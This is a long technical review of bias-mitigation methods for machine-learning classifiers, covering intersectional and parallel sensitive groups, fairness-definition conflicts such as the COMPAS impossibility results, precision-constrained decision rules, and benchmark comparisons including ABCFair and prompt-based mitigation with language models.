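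Post-processing has a consistent but modest advantage. Each result's distance from perfect combines accuracy or F1 with a gap between groups in approval rates or true positive rates. The best post-processing method was closer to perfect than the best in-processing method in 79.2% of comparisons, and closer than the best pre-processing method in 72.8%. The average differences in distance were only 0.03 and 0.02, respectively. With the fairness methods, differences in accuracy between groups grew by two points on average.

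The two winning methods, equalized odds post-processing and reject option classification, both need S at decision time. The result is useful to a company that trains on private data and knows its applicants' groups. For a lender that can't use S in decisions, reweighing balances fairness and accuracy more steadily than Learning Fair Representations, though the latter reduces gaps further. Exponentiated gradient is the safer choice if accuracy matters most. Angelozzi and Arcolezi didn't test group-blind post-processing, and doing so might have changed that advice.

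### Prompts in place of training

A user of a large language model may be unable to train anything but can still choose what goes into the prompt. In prompt-based mitigation, the user describes each person in words and shows the model a few past cases with their outcomes. To make the predictions fairer, the user might include equal numbers of cases from each group, include only cases from the disadvantaged group, or change some of the outcomes. Choosing examples by group requires S for those past cases but not necessarily for the new applicant.

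In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared eight such methods with eight conventional ones on six tasks about income, reoffending and credit. The language model was GPT-4o-mini, and the prompts contained 16 examples, except in one baseline that had none. On average, the conventional methods had 48% smaller gaps in favourable predictions, 60% smaller gaps in true positive rates and 11% higher accuracy. They also tested four stronger models from 2025, including GPT-5, on the two Adult tasks. Conventional methods were significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons, though newer language models may do better.

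Averages over eight methods hide some good results and how unreliable those results are. When prompted with a balanced set of examples, GPT-4o-mini had a gap of only 1.5 points between men and women on COMPAS, smaller than any conventional method achieved. The same strategy left a gap of 55.1 points between racial groups there, which a company that checked only sex would have missed.

Earlier studies had reported better results for prompts. Li and colleagues trace part of the difference to those studies' test sets, which had equal numbers of each group and outcome. When they switched from balanced test sets to ones with natural proportions, the average gap in favourable predictions more than doubled.

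Much of the remaining disadvantage seems to come from access to data. A prompt with 16 examples leaves out almost all of the training set, whereas conventional methods use all of it. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models on the full training data, combined with conventional pre-processing, the gaps shrank by 42% to 54% compared with prompting. The fine-tuned models were about as fair as the conventional methods, with no significant advantage in any fairness comparison, and were significantly better in 37.5% of the comparisons of predictive performance. Fine-tuning took an average of 1.1 hours and cost an average of $8.32 per task and strategy. Most companies could afford that, but fine-tuning requires the same labelled records as conventional training, so it doesn't help a user who turned to prompts because those records weren't available.

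## How the sensitive groups are defined

A bank can approve men and women at equal rates, and Black and white applicants at equal rates, and still approve white men far more often than Black men. It will notice this gap only if it compares groups defined by both race and sex. How it defines the groups also affects which bias-mitigation methods it can use and how strict a given fairness limit is.

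### Three group formats

The two-group format usually compares an advantaged group with everyone else. The categorical format allows any number of groups, but each person belongs to exactly one. These groups can be the values of a single attribute, such as five racial categories, or intersections of several attributes. In the parallel format, each person belongs to several groups at once, one for each attribute.

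The number of groups grows quickly when attributes are combined. With two sexes, five racial categories, four age bands and two disability statuses, the parallel format has 2 + 5 + 4 + 2 = 13 groups and the intersectional format has 2 × 5 × 4 × 2 = 80. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) notes that studying every subgroup separately can become computationally infeasible, and that recent bias audits mostly ignore intersections.

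Most methods can handle intersections, because a programmer can merge sex and race into one feature with a value for each combination. Parallel groups, which treat sex and race separately, are harder because they overlap. With group-specific thresholds, a Black woman would have one cutoff as a woman and another as a Black person. A training penalty, like those in the two fairret methods, avoids this problem because it can cover both attributes at once.

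Running a method once for each attribute is a poor substitute for handling the attributes together. Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* that the second run can undo the first. For example, if the bank reweighs its data for sex and then again for race, the new weights no longer balance the data by sex.

### Equal rates by sex and race, unequal rates within them

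Suppose the bank has equal numbers of applicants in four groups and approves these shares:

| | White | Black | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Women | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the parallel format, the demographic parity violation is zero, so a method that works on parallel groups would leave the model unchanged. In the intersectional format, the violation relative to the mean is |60/50 − 1| = 0.2. The lowest rate is 67% of the highest, so the model would also fail the four-fifths rule.

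If the bank compared white men with everyone else, the approval rates would be 60% and 47%. The bank would see that white men do well, but not that Black women do equally well. If it then raised approvals for "everyone else", some of the extra loans would go to Black women.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give an extreme example in which a classifier selects all Black men and white women and nobody else. It still selects 50% of each sex and 50% of each race. They call this fairness gerrymandering, and found similar violations when they applied standard machine-learning methods to real data. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) gives an example from predicting reoffending, in which ethnicity was reduced to two categories and correcting for it left gaps between groups defined by both gender and ethnicity.

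### Why intersections can't have the smaller violation

One of ABCFair's baselines looked wrong because a group's approval rate is a weighted average of its subgroups' rates. To turn this into a general bound, write r for the overall approval rate, r(g) for the rate in subgroup g, and w(g) for that subgroup's share of all women. Then

r(women) / r − 1 = sum over subgroups of women of w(g) × [ r(g) / r − 1 ]

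The departure for women is an average of the departures for their subgroups, and an average can't be further from zero than every term in it. In the example, women's subgroups depart by −0.2 and +0.2, which cancel. The same calculation works for men and for every racial group, so the intersectional violation is always at least as large as the parallel one.

The argument also works for equal opportunity if w(g) is the subgroup's share of women who repay. But it requires the intersections to use the same categories as the single attributes. If the bank checked ten age bands in the parallel format but only two in the intersections, the parallel violation could be larger than the intersectional one.

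### ABCFair's results by format

Defrance and colleagues measured violations in all three formats on the task of predicting public health insurance, with sex, age and race as the sensitive features. These are the published violations for the unconstrained model:

| Output and definition | Two groups | Parallel | Intersectional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft scores, demographic parity | 0.046 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
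| Soft scores, equal opportunity | 0.021 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Hard decisions, demographic parity | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

In the first row, the same model's violation is ten times larger for intersections than for two groups. A limit such as 0.10 therefore has little meaning until the bank specifies the groups.

The last row contains the doubtful baseline mentioned earlier. The correct intersectional violation is probably about 1, because the loosest intersectional limit in that row is 1.00, and in every other row and format the benchmark's loosest limit is close to the unconstrained model's violation. The row's two figures look swapped, but a swap would make the intersectional violation 0.50, and seven of the ten methods never got below 0.75, even at strengths weak enough to leave the model almost unchanged. The bound could also fail if the two formats used different age or race categories,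 but Defrance and colleagues state that it holds in their benchmark.

They also report that methods perform better under a parallel limit than under an intersectional limit of the same size. For example, with an equal opportunity limit of 0.10, exponentiated gradient has an AUROC of 69.3% for parallel groups and 68.2% for intersections. This is almost inevitable because any model that meets a limit for the intersections also meets it for the single attributes, so the parallel format leaves at least as many models to choose from.

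A fairer comparison uses limits that are equally strict relative to the starting violation. These are AUROCs for soft scores and demographic parity, with both limits a little over 70% of the unconstrained model's violation:

| Method | Intersectional, limit 0.35 | Parallel, limit 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| fairret KLproj | 81.2% | 81.2% |
| fairret Norm | 80.8% | 79.9% |
| Prejudice Remover | 80.2% | 79.2% |
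| LAFTR | 80.1% | 74.6% |
| Exponentiated Gradient | 70.5% | 66.3% |
| Error Parity | 68.5% | 68.0% |

The best method stays the same, and only the last two trade places. LAFTR's drop of 5.5 points would matter to someone who had chosen it based on the intersectional results.

The format makes more difference for hard decisions. With two groups, seven methods met a limit of 0.05, which is less than half the starting violation, and six of them had accuracies between 78.5% and 78.9%. With parallel groups, only exponentiated gradient and Error Parity met a limit of 0.30, even though this limit is looser, at 60% of the starting violation. Neither method accepts parallel groups directly. They may have succeeded anyway because, according to the bound, a method that equalizes the intersections also narrows the gaps between the sexes and between racial groups.

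### When fairness for one attribute harms another

Many users correct for bias on a single sensitive attribute. Chen and colleagues tested how this affects the attribute left out. They applied 11 methods to five datasets: census income, COMPAS, credit card defaults, and two years of a US survey of healthcare use. Each dataset had two sensitive attributes with two values each. The researchers used four types of model (logistic regression, support vector machines, random forests and neural networks) and repeated every experiment on 20 random splits.

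Six of the methods appear above. Of the other five, Meta Fair Classifier is an in-processing method and calibrated equalized odds is a post-processing method. Fair-SMOTE adds synthetic records until groups and outcomes are balanced. MAAT combines a model trained for accuracy with models trained for fairness on each attribute. FairMask replaces the sensitive features of new applicants with values predicted from their other features.

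The first two result columns below cover the attribute that each method ignored. The last two cover intersections of the two attributes when each method handled both. An effect counts as large if it is statistically significant and, roughly, if a random run with the method beats a random run without it at least 71% of the time, or loses to it at least that often.

| Method | Ignored attribute less fair | Large effect | Intersections fairer | Large effect |
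|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAAT | 29.2% | 4.2% | 98.3% | 71.7% |
| FairMask | 50.0% | 18.3% | 93.3% | 68.3% |
| Reweighing | 49.2% | 2.5% | 90.0% | 68.3% |
| Equalized odds post-processing | 22.5% | 3.3% | 85.0% | 51.7% |
| Prejudice Remover | 70.8% | 45.0% | 75.0% | 53.3% |
| Disparate Impact Remover | 54.2% | 1.7% | 68.3% | 43.3% |
| Calibrated equalized odds | 37.5% | 4.2% | 61.7% | 43.3% |
| Fair-SMOTE | 88.3% | 63.3% | 56.7% | 38.3% |
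| Adversarial debiasing | 64.2% | 40.0% | 36.7% | 31.7% |
| Meta Fair Classifier | 81.7% | 69.2% | 28.3% | 16.7% |
| Reject option classification | 85.0% | 68.3% | 6.7% | 0.0% |

Fairness on the ignored attribute fell in 57.5% of scenarios on average and in up to 88.3%. The average alone is weak evidence of harm, because a method with no effect on that attribute would still appear to reduce its fairness about half the time by chance. Reweighing fits this pattern. It reduced fairness in 49.2% of scenarios, but by a large amount in only 2.5%. Large declines are better evidence of harm, and they occurred in 29.1% of scenarios on average and in more than 60% for Fair-SMOTE, Meta Fair Classifier and reject option classification.

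Chen and colleagues explain how this can happen with reject option classification, which changes uncertain decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group. Non-white men and white women each have one advantaged and one disadvantaged attribute, so predictions about them tend to be uncertain. A correction for sex turns some white women's rejections into approvals and some non-white men's approvals into rejections, which widens the racial gap.

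They also found less harm where the two attributes were more positively correlated, meaning that people advantaged on one were more often advantaged on the other. The rank correlation between harm and attribute correlation was −0.64, but it is based on only ten tasks from five datasets, and the attributes were weakly correlated in all of them. Something besides attribute correlation must also matter, because the two healthcare datasets have almost identical correlations between sex and race, yet harm occurred in 64% to 74% of scenarios in one and 49% to 52% in the other.

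### Which methods did best on intersections

When Chen and colleagues included both attributes, MAAT, FairMask and reweighing improved intersectional fairness most often. The ranking by size of improvement was slightly different. Prejudice Remover reduced the largest gap in approval rates by 41.7%, more than any other method, but FairMask achieved the largest reductions on the two measures based on error rates, 34.9% and 32.0%.

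Chen and colleagues also compared each method with a crude baseline that replaces a growing share of a model's predictions with the most common outcome. This makes the model fairer by giving more people the same prediction, but it also makes the predictions less useful, so any good method should achieve a better trade-off between fairness and performance. MAAT did so in 81.2% of cases, FairMask in 80.6% and reweighing in 76.9%, but the average for all 11 methods was 52.4%. The methods reduced both fairness and performance in 18.4% of cases.

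Accuracy fell only slightly more with two attributes than with one, by an average of 2.4% compared with 2.1%. The average loss in F1 score roughly doubled, from 0.8% to 1.7%, but most of that increase came from Prejudice Remover, whose loss rose from 3.4% to 10.4%. Without that method, the average would have risen from 0.6% to 0.9%.

Chen and colleagues developed MAAT themselves, and three of the four model types used default settings, so MAAT's narrow lead is weak evidence that it is the best choice. Reweighing, an older and simpler method, came close to it and slightly improved the F1 score. The study had only four intersectional groups per dataset and didn't test thresholds with a tolerance, the version that performed best in Cruz and Hardt's experiment. Chen and colleagues' ranking may not hold for those thresholds or for a bank with dozens of groups.

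### Later methods and tests

*Diversity Drives Fairness* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced FairHOME, which changes the input to a trained model. If an applicant is a Black woman, for example, FairHOME also runs the model on otherwise identical applicants with every other combination of sex and race, then combines the results by vote or average. Across 24 tasks, it improved intersectional fairness by 47.5% on average, 9.6 percentage points more than the best of seven other methods, and reduced performance by 0.1% to 2.7%, depending on the measure.

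FairHOME produces the same set of altered applicants for everyone with the same income and debts, so the final decision no longer depends directly on sex or race, and the bank doesn't need to know either for new applicants. But a model trained without sex or race as inputs would give all altered versions of an applicant the same score, so FairHOME would change nothing. Gaps that arise through other features, known as the redlining effect, would remain.

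A penalty during training can also reduce those gaps. *MIFair* (2026) applies one to the Adult census data, where the gaps between all pairs of subgroups shrank towards zero as the penalty grew. All of them ended between -0.2 and 0.2, which the paper describes as a commonly accepted range. That range is generous, because the approval rates of 60% and 40% in the earlier example differ by 0.2, which is right at its limit.

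Combining methods gives less predictable results. *FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) presents a tool that tests 12 techniques, alone and together, on intersectional groups. On synthetic clinical data, combinations produced larger average improvements than single methods, with a modest loss of performance. But each synthetic dataset contained a kind of bias that one of the techniques was meant to correct. On data from real patients with an irregular heartbeat, where the task was to predict two-year stroke risk, some combinations improved both fairness and accuracy, while others had no effect or made the results worse. A hospital would have to test a combination on its own patients' data before relying on it.

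### Searching for the worst subgroup

Listing every intersection becomes impractical with many attributes, so Kearns and colleagues search for the subgroup with the worst violation. For demographic parity, they require every subgroup g in a large collection to satisfy

P(g) × | r(g) − r | ≤ γ

P(g) is the subgroup's share of the population, and γ is the limit. Multiplying by P(g) gives small groups less weight.

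Their training procedure resembles a game between a learner and an auditor:

1. The learner trains a classifier.
2. The auditor tries to predict the classifier's decisions from the sensitive features alone. If it can, the people it picks out form a subgroup with an unusual rate.
3. If that subgroup's violation exceeds γ, the learner changes the cost of errors on its members and trains again.

The process repeats thousands of times, and the final model uses a classifier picked at random from those trained along the way. Kearns and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient algorithm can find the worst subgroup in every case. Ordinary learning algorithms often work well in practice, but an auditor that finds nothing has not shown that every subgroup is treated fairly.

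Kearns and colleagues tested the procedure on data about 1,994 US communities, to predict which had high rates of violent crime. They used 18 sensitive features, mostly about racial composition, and compared false positive rates. Their models' error ranged from about 12% with a fairness violation of 0.025 to about 21% with no violation, while predicting low crime everywhere would be wrong about 30% of the time. These results show that a model can protect a very large number of subgroups and still be useful. But they measured both error and fairness on the training data, so the violations could be larger in new data.

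### Small groups and uncertain rates

Finer groups contain fewer people, which makes their rates harder to estimate. If a bank approves a share p of n people in a group, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is

p ± 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )

For an observed rate of 40%, this gives:

| People in the group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 25 | 21% to 59% |
| 100 | 30% to 50% |
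| 400 | 35% to 45% |
| 2,500 | 38% to 42% |

If the overall rate is 50%, a group of 25 people could have no violation or a violation above 0.5. Equal opportunity makes this uncertainty worse because it counts only people who repay. In a group of 100 people, 50 of whom repay, the interval for the true positive rate depends only on those 50.

Taking the largest violation over many groups biases the measured unfairness upward. Suppose a bank has 16 intersectional groups of 100 people each, and the true approval rate is exactly 50% in all of them. In a typical sample, at least one group will be about 10 points from the mean by chance, a relative violation of about 0.2. That is as large as the violation in the earlier four-group example, where the unfairness was real.

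Small samples are a good reason to use coarser groups. A bank with 25 Black women among its past borrowers can't find a reliable cutoff for them, and a correction fitted to so few people may make their treatment worse. Narla's failed threshold corrections improved when he set a minimum group size, and Tomar found that just retraining an unconstrained model often appeared to harm an intersectional group. Defrance and colleagues merged the smaller racial categories to preserve statistical power, even though most of their datasets had more than a million people.

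Coarser groups can also hide serious harm, and so can size weighting, as in the definition of Kearns and colleagues. If a bank rejects every member of a group that makes up 2% of its applicants, and approves 50% of applicants overall, the weighted violation is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. In the earlier four-group example, it is 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. A limit of 0.02 would therefore permit the bank to reject everyone in the small group but forbid the 10-point departures in the large ones.

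A bank can use different groups for correcting a model and for checking it. It can fit the correction on groups large enough to support it, then report rates and confidence intervals for finer groups, combining several years of records where it can. New York City already requires audits of hiring tools to report results for combinations of sex and race. For the excluded 2%, even 100 applicants would be enough to rule out chance, because a group with a true approval rate of 50% would almost never have 100 rejections in a row.

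## Which fairness definition is targeted

Once a bank has chosen its groups, it has to decide what should be equal across them, such as approval rates or error rates. A model can be perfectly fair by one definition and very unfair by another, so a method that ranks first under one definition may rank last under another.

### What equal selection rates cost

Suppose an employer has 100 applicants from group A, of whom 50 qualify, and 100 from group B, of whom 20 qualify. A perfect classifier selects exactly those 70 people. Its true positive rate is 100% in both groups, so it satisfies equal opportunity, but it selects 50% of group A and 20% of group B.

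Demographic parity requires the employer to select the same number, s, from each group. If s is between 20 and 50, the employer rejects 50 − s qualified people in group A and selects s − 20 unqualified people in group B. The total number of errors is

(50 − s) + (s − 20) = 30

Accuracy therefore falls from 100% to 85% for any s in this range, and further outside it. But equally accurate choices affect people very differently:

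| Selected from each group | Qualified people rejected (all in A) | Unqualified people selected (all in B) | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 0 | 40% | 100% |
| 35 | 15 | 15 | 70% | 100% |
| 50 | 0 | 30 | 100% | 100% |

The last row satisfies both demographic parity and equal opportunity, but it fails equalized odds because the false positive rate is 0% in group A and 38% in group B.

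When the groups differ in size, accuracy falls least if only the smaller group's decisions change. The loss of accuracy is then the smaller group's share of all applicants times the gap in qualification rates. If group A had 800 people and group B had 200, a 30-point gap would reduce accuracy by 0.2 × 30, or 6 percentage points.

If a violation is measured as the largest relative departure of a group's rate from the overall rate, the perfect classifier has a violation of 0.43 for demographic parity and 0 for equal opportunity. The classifier that selects 35 from each group has violations of 0 and 0.27, respectively. A benchmark that ranked the two classifiers by fairness would therefore reverse their order if it switched from one definition to the other.

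### Two impossibility results

The dispute over COMPAS involved a conflict of this kind. Northpointe, the company that developed the tool, answered ProPublica's complaint about unequal false positive rates by pointing to equal precision, meaning that Black and white defendants rated high-risk went on to reoffend at about the same rate. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be right, because in any group

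false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × true positive rate

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group with a positive outcome. If two groups have different base rates but the same precision and true positive rate, their false positive rates must differ, as long as the classifier makes some correct and some incorrect selections.

Suppose the employer's classifier has a precision and a true positive rate of 80% in both groups. It selects 40 qualified and 10 unqualified people from group A, and 16 qualified and 4 unqualified people from group B. The false positive rate is 20% in group A (10 of 50 unqualified people) and 5% in group B (4 of 80).

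In Chouldechova's COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and true positive rates were equal across the two groups, the false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. Moving the cutoffs can shift the disparity between false positive and false negative rates, but can't remove it from both while precision stays equal.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They consider three conditions:

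- **Calibration within groups:** in each group, a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of a positive outcome.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people with positive outcomes have the same average score in each group.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people with negative outcomes have the same average score in each group.

All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. To see why, let y be the average score of people with positive outcomes and x that of people with negative outcomes. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, or

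(1 − p) × x = p × (1 − y)

For group A, with p = 0.5, this gives x = 1 − y. For group B, with p = 0.2, it gives x = (1 − y)/4. The balance conditions require the same x and y in both groups, so the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction.

### When approximate versions can hold together

Exact equality is rarely the goal in practice, but Kleinberg and colleagues proved that allowing a tolerance only partly resolves the conflict between fairness definitions. As the tolerance shrinks towards zero, the definitions can be met together only if the data come close to perfect prediction or equal base rates. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) contains a similar theorem for calibration combined with two constraints on errors, but its bound is deliberately loose. Neither result shows what a bank can achieve with a tolerance of, say, five points.

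In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed a small margin of error and found many models with nearly equal false positive rates, false negative rates and precision across groups, even when base rates differed moderately. They supported the analysis with experiments on five real datasets.

An invented example shows how a tolerance helps. Suppose 50 of 100 people qualify in group A and 40 of 100 in group B:

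| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people selected | 40 | 33 |
| Unqualified people selected | 10 | 10 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 82.5% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 16.7% |
| Precision | 80% | 76.7% |

All three gaps are below five points. If only 20 people in group B qualified, the gaps could not all stay that small, because keeping group B's true and false positive rates within five points of group A's would limit group B's precision to 59%.

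Even that case can become possible if the employer selects fewer people. If it selects 25 qualified people and one unqualified person from group A, and 10 qualified people from group B, all three gaps are again below five points. This fits another finding by Bell and colleagues, that a tighter limit on the number of selections, such as a fixed number of loans, can leave more models to choose from.

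The combinations of rates are arithmetically consistent, but the available features may not allow any model to reach them. In the table, for instance, the classifier has to be slightly better at judging group B than group A. The result also depends on measuring gaps as differences. In the selective example, false positive rates of 2% and 0% are only two points apart, but the largest relative departure is 1.6, which would fail almost any limit in a benchmark like ABCFair.

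Whether fairness definitions conflict also depends on which ones are combined. Bell and colleagues also analyse accuracy in place of precision, and in that case all the definitions can be met exactly, without tolerating small differences between groups. For example, if the false positive and false negative rates are both 20% in every group, accuracy is 80% in every group, whatever the base rates.

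### How the definition changes the best rule

The definition also determines what kind of decision rule is best. For demographic parity or equal true positive rates, the best rule sets a minimum score for each group, as already described. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) extends this result to limits that allow some disparity.

Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022) proved in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* that when a bank's decisions must be equally precise across groups, the most profitable rule may set a maximum score for one group, so that the bank rejects the applicants in that group who are most likely to repay.

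Precision is the average repayment probability of the people the bank approves. If the bank starts with a group's best applicants and works down, this average can never fall below the group's base rate. To match another group's precision when it is lower than that base rate, the bank has to leave out some of the best applicants. To approve as many people as possible at that precision, the bank approves everyone up to a maximum score.

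Baumann and colleagues illustrate this with three simulated populations. In their simulation, a bank gains 7 from a repaid loan and loses 3 from a default, so without a fairness constraint it approves every applicant whose probability of repaying is above 0.3.

| | Population 1 | Population 2 | Population 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, lower group | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Base rate, higher group | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
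| Size of the higher group | Same as lower | Same as lower | One tenth of lower |
| Original precision, lower and higher group | 0.65 and 0.63 | 0.51 and 0.63 | 0.51 and 0.63 |
| New rule, lower group | Approve above 0.27 | Approve above 0.44 | Approve above 0.37 |
| New rule, higher group | Approve above 0.33 | Approve above 0.08 | Approve below 0.84 |
| New precision, both groups | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

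In populations 2 and 3, the constraint makes loans harder to get for the group with the lower base rate. In population 3, the bank also rejects about the most reliable 12% of the group with the higher base rate while lending to that group's least reliable members. The bank does this because the higher group is so small that these decisions cost it less than raising the lower group's cutoff further.

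*Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022) gives a condition that rules out such cases. Minimum scores are enough if, at the ordinary cutoff, precision in every group is at least as high as the highest base rate in any group. Population 1 meets this condition because 0.63 is above 0.60. Populations 2 and 3 don't, but minimum scores are still best in population 2, so failing the condition means only that they may not be optimal. Zeng and colleagues prove that minimum scores stop being optimal when the condition fails and the less qualified group is a large enough majority, as in population 3.

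The bank in the lending example passes the test because its precision is 92% in group A and 82.5% in group B, both above the highest base rate of 75%. Zeng and colleagues built this test into their algorithm, FairBayes-DPP, which first estimates each person's probability of a positive outcome and then runs the test. If the test passes, the algorithm sets a minimum score for each group. If it fails, Zeng and colleagues recommend considering another fairness definition.

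Requiring equal precision can have harsh effects even with ordinary cutoffs. Baumann and colleagues applied this requirement to COMPAS data, where a positive decision means detention. When they treated releasing someone who reoffends as ten times as bad as detaining someone who wouldn't, the best common cutoff was a risk of 0.15. Requiring equal precision changed the cutoff to 0.27 for white defendants and 0.05 for non-white defendants, nearly all of whom would then be detained.

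Requiring equal false omission rates as well makes the problem worse. Baumann and colleagues proved that in every group but one, the best rule then rejects some people while accepting others with lower probabilities. In his later dissertation, Baumann writes that there is reason to question whether fairness constraints are appropriate, because in some cases they leave a subgroup much worse off.

These results show a limit of methods that can apply only one kind of rule. The error-parity package doesn't offer equal precision as a target. A similar tool that could set only minimum scores would have to use population 2's cutoffs in population 3, and the bank would earn about 3% less, as calculated from the simulated distributions. Many banks would accept that loss to avoid rejecting their best applicants.

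Reweighing can't be set to target precision either, because its formula balances labels between groups, which suits demographic parity. A training penalty can target precision, as the fairret methods do, but Zeng and colleagues warn that such a penalty may be hard to optimise. Precision depends on who the model selects, so the constraint isn't linear in the model's predictions, and training may settle on a local optimum far from the best solution.

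### ABCFair's results for two definitions

The theory shows that changing the fairness definition can reverse a ranking of methods, and ABCFair offers some evidence on how often this happens in practice. Defrance and colleagues published soft-score results for demographic parity and equal opportunity, both for predicting public health insurance.

These are the best AUROCs within limits on fairness violation that are similarly strict for the two definitions. The parallel limit is a little under half of the unconstrained model's violation for both definitions. The intersectional limit is 73% of that model's violation for demographic parity and 65% for equal opportunity.

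| Method | Parallel, demographic parity (0.08) | Parallel, equal opportunity (0.10) | Intersectional, demographic parity (0.35) | Intersectional, equal opportunity (0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Repairer | none | none | 78.8% | none |
| Label Flipping | none | none | none | none |
| Prevalence Sampling | none | none | 80.4% | none |
| Learning Fair Representations | 63.0% | none | 63.0% | 63.0% |
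| fairret Norm | 79.9% | 80.8% | 80.8% | 81.0% |
| fairret KLproj | 81.2% | 81.2% | 81.2% | 81.2% |
| LAFTR | 67.3% | 67.3% | 80.1% | 74.6% |
| Prejudice Remover | 79.2% | 78.7% | 80.2% | 79.2% |
| Exponentiated Gradient | 65.1% | 69.3% | 70.5% | 69.3% |
| Error Parity | 68.0% | 68.8% | 68.5% | 69.2% |

fairret KLproj is the best method whichever definition is targeted, ranking first in every column and matching the unconstrained model. The definition matters more for the other methods. With intersectional groups, Prevalence Sampling ranks third for demographic parity but never meets the equal opportunity limit, and LAFTR's AUROC is 5.5 points lower for equal opportunity than for demographic parity. Someone who chose either method from its demographic parity results could therefore get much worse results for equal opportunity.

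Defrance and colleagues conclude more broadly that pre-processing is more efficient at improving a single definition, while improving one definition with in-processing improves them all. The claim about pre-processing doesn't fit their tables. The two pre-processing methods that target demographic parity, Data Repairer and Learning Fair Representations, both do worse on it than the fairret methods and Prejudice Remover.

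Their evidence for the second half is that LAFTR and Prejudice Remover reach efficient trade-offs on equal opportunity without targeting it. Prejudice Remover supports this well, because it targets only demographic parity yet reduced the intersectional equal opportunity violation from 0.31 to below 0.10, while AUROC fell 2.9 points to 78.3%.

LAFTR is a poor example. Defrance and colleagues classify it as targeting equalized odds, which includes equal true positive rates, so equal opportunity is hardly an unintended benefit. Its trade-off is also inefficient at strict limits, since getting below 0.10 reduced its AUROC to 61.7%, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The other three in-processing methods can target both definitions, so they can't be used to test the claim, which leaves one clear case on one dataset.

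Defrance and colleagues suggest that these methods address bias at a deeper level. A simpler explanation is that one group may start behind on both measures. In the lending example, group B has a lower approval rate (40% against 65%) and a lower true positive rate (66% against 80%). Lowering its cutoff to 0.4 adds 20 approvals and raises its rates to 50% and 75%, so both gaps shrink. If the bank then approves another 30 group B applicants to reach full demographic parity, and 10 of them repay, group B's true positive rate reaches 85%. The gap is then 5 points in group B's favour, still smaller than the original 14.

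The employer's perfect classifier starts with no gap in true positive rates, but selecting 35 people from each group creates one. So whether pursuing one fairness definition helps satisfy another depends on the starting gaps as well as the method.

The published tables also leave out equal precision, the definition for which theory predicts the most unusual rules.

### Evolved sample weights

In *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) tested whether the benefit of one method depends on the fairness definition. They compared three ways to weight training records: equal weights, reweighing, and weights found by a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection.

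The algorithm gives each combination of group and label a weight between 0 and 2. It starts with 20 random sets of weights and trains a random forest with each. It then favours the sets with the best trade-offs between performance and fairness, combines and randomly alters them, and repeats this for 50 generations, which makes 1,000 models per run. Equal weights and reweighing also had 1,000 models per run, but those models differed only in their random seed.

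Saini and colleagues used nine public datasets with 303 to 6,172 records, and two hospital datasets on depression after childbirth. They paired each of two performance measures, accuracy and AUROC, with each of two fairness measures. The first fairness measure was the largest difference in approval rates between groups. The second, subgroup false negative fairness, was based on the difference between each group's false negative rate and the overall rate. This difference was multiplied by the share of people who were in that group and had a positive label, and the largest result across groups was the score. The 11 datasets, three weightings and four pairs of measures gave 132 experiments, each repeated on 20 train-test splits.

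They scored each Pareto frontier by its hypervolume, the area of the trade-off plot that the frontier dominates. A larger area means better or more varied trade-offs. The estimates in the last column come from a statistical model of all the datasets together:

| Performance measure | Fairness measure | Datasets where evolved weights beat both alternatives | Estimated advantage over equal weights |
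|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Demographic parity | 10 of 11 | 0.65 |
| AUROC | Demographic parity | 7 of 11 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy | False negatives | 2 of 11 | 0.20 |
| AUROC | False negatives | 5 of 11 | 0.05 (not significant) |

Many of the hypervolumes were already close to their maximum of 1, so these estimates are probably not plain differences in area, and only their relative sizes are easy to interpret. The benefit depended significantly on the fairness measure but not on the performance measure. Reweighing did not differ significantly from equal weights for either fairness definition.

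Saini and colleagues think demographic parity gained more because a model can satisfy it by making outcomes worse. They give an example with two people in group A and four in group B. The model first accepts nobody from group A and three people from group B. After the weights change, it still accepts nobody from group A and accepts only one person from group B. Accuracy stays at 67% and the gap in acceptance rates falls from 0.75 to 0.25, but nobody in group A is better off.

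This is a weakness of demographic parity, but it doesn't explain the difference between the two measures. The false negative measure also improves in the same example, from 0.11 to 0.06, because the model now rejects a qualified person in group B.

Some of the apparent effect of the fairness definition may also come from the formula used to measure fairness. In the example, the same change in decisions lowers the demographic parity measure by 0.50 but the false negative measure by only about 0.06, because the formula for the false negative measure multiplies by the group's share of positive cases. When a measure's values are this small, there is less area to gain, and chance variation in accuracy can more easily hide an improvement.

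The comparison also favoured evolved weights. The genetic algorithm could try many different trade-offs, while the other two strategies could only retrain with new seeds, and more varied results tend to score a higher hypervolume. A stronger test would compare evolved weights with reweighing at several strengths, and measure both kinds of violation as plain differences between group rates.

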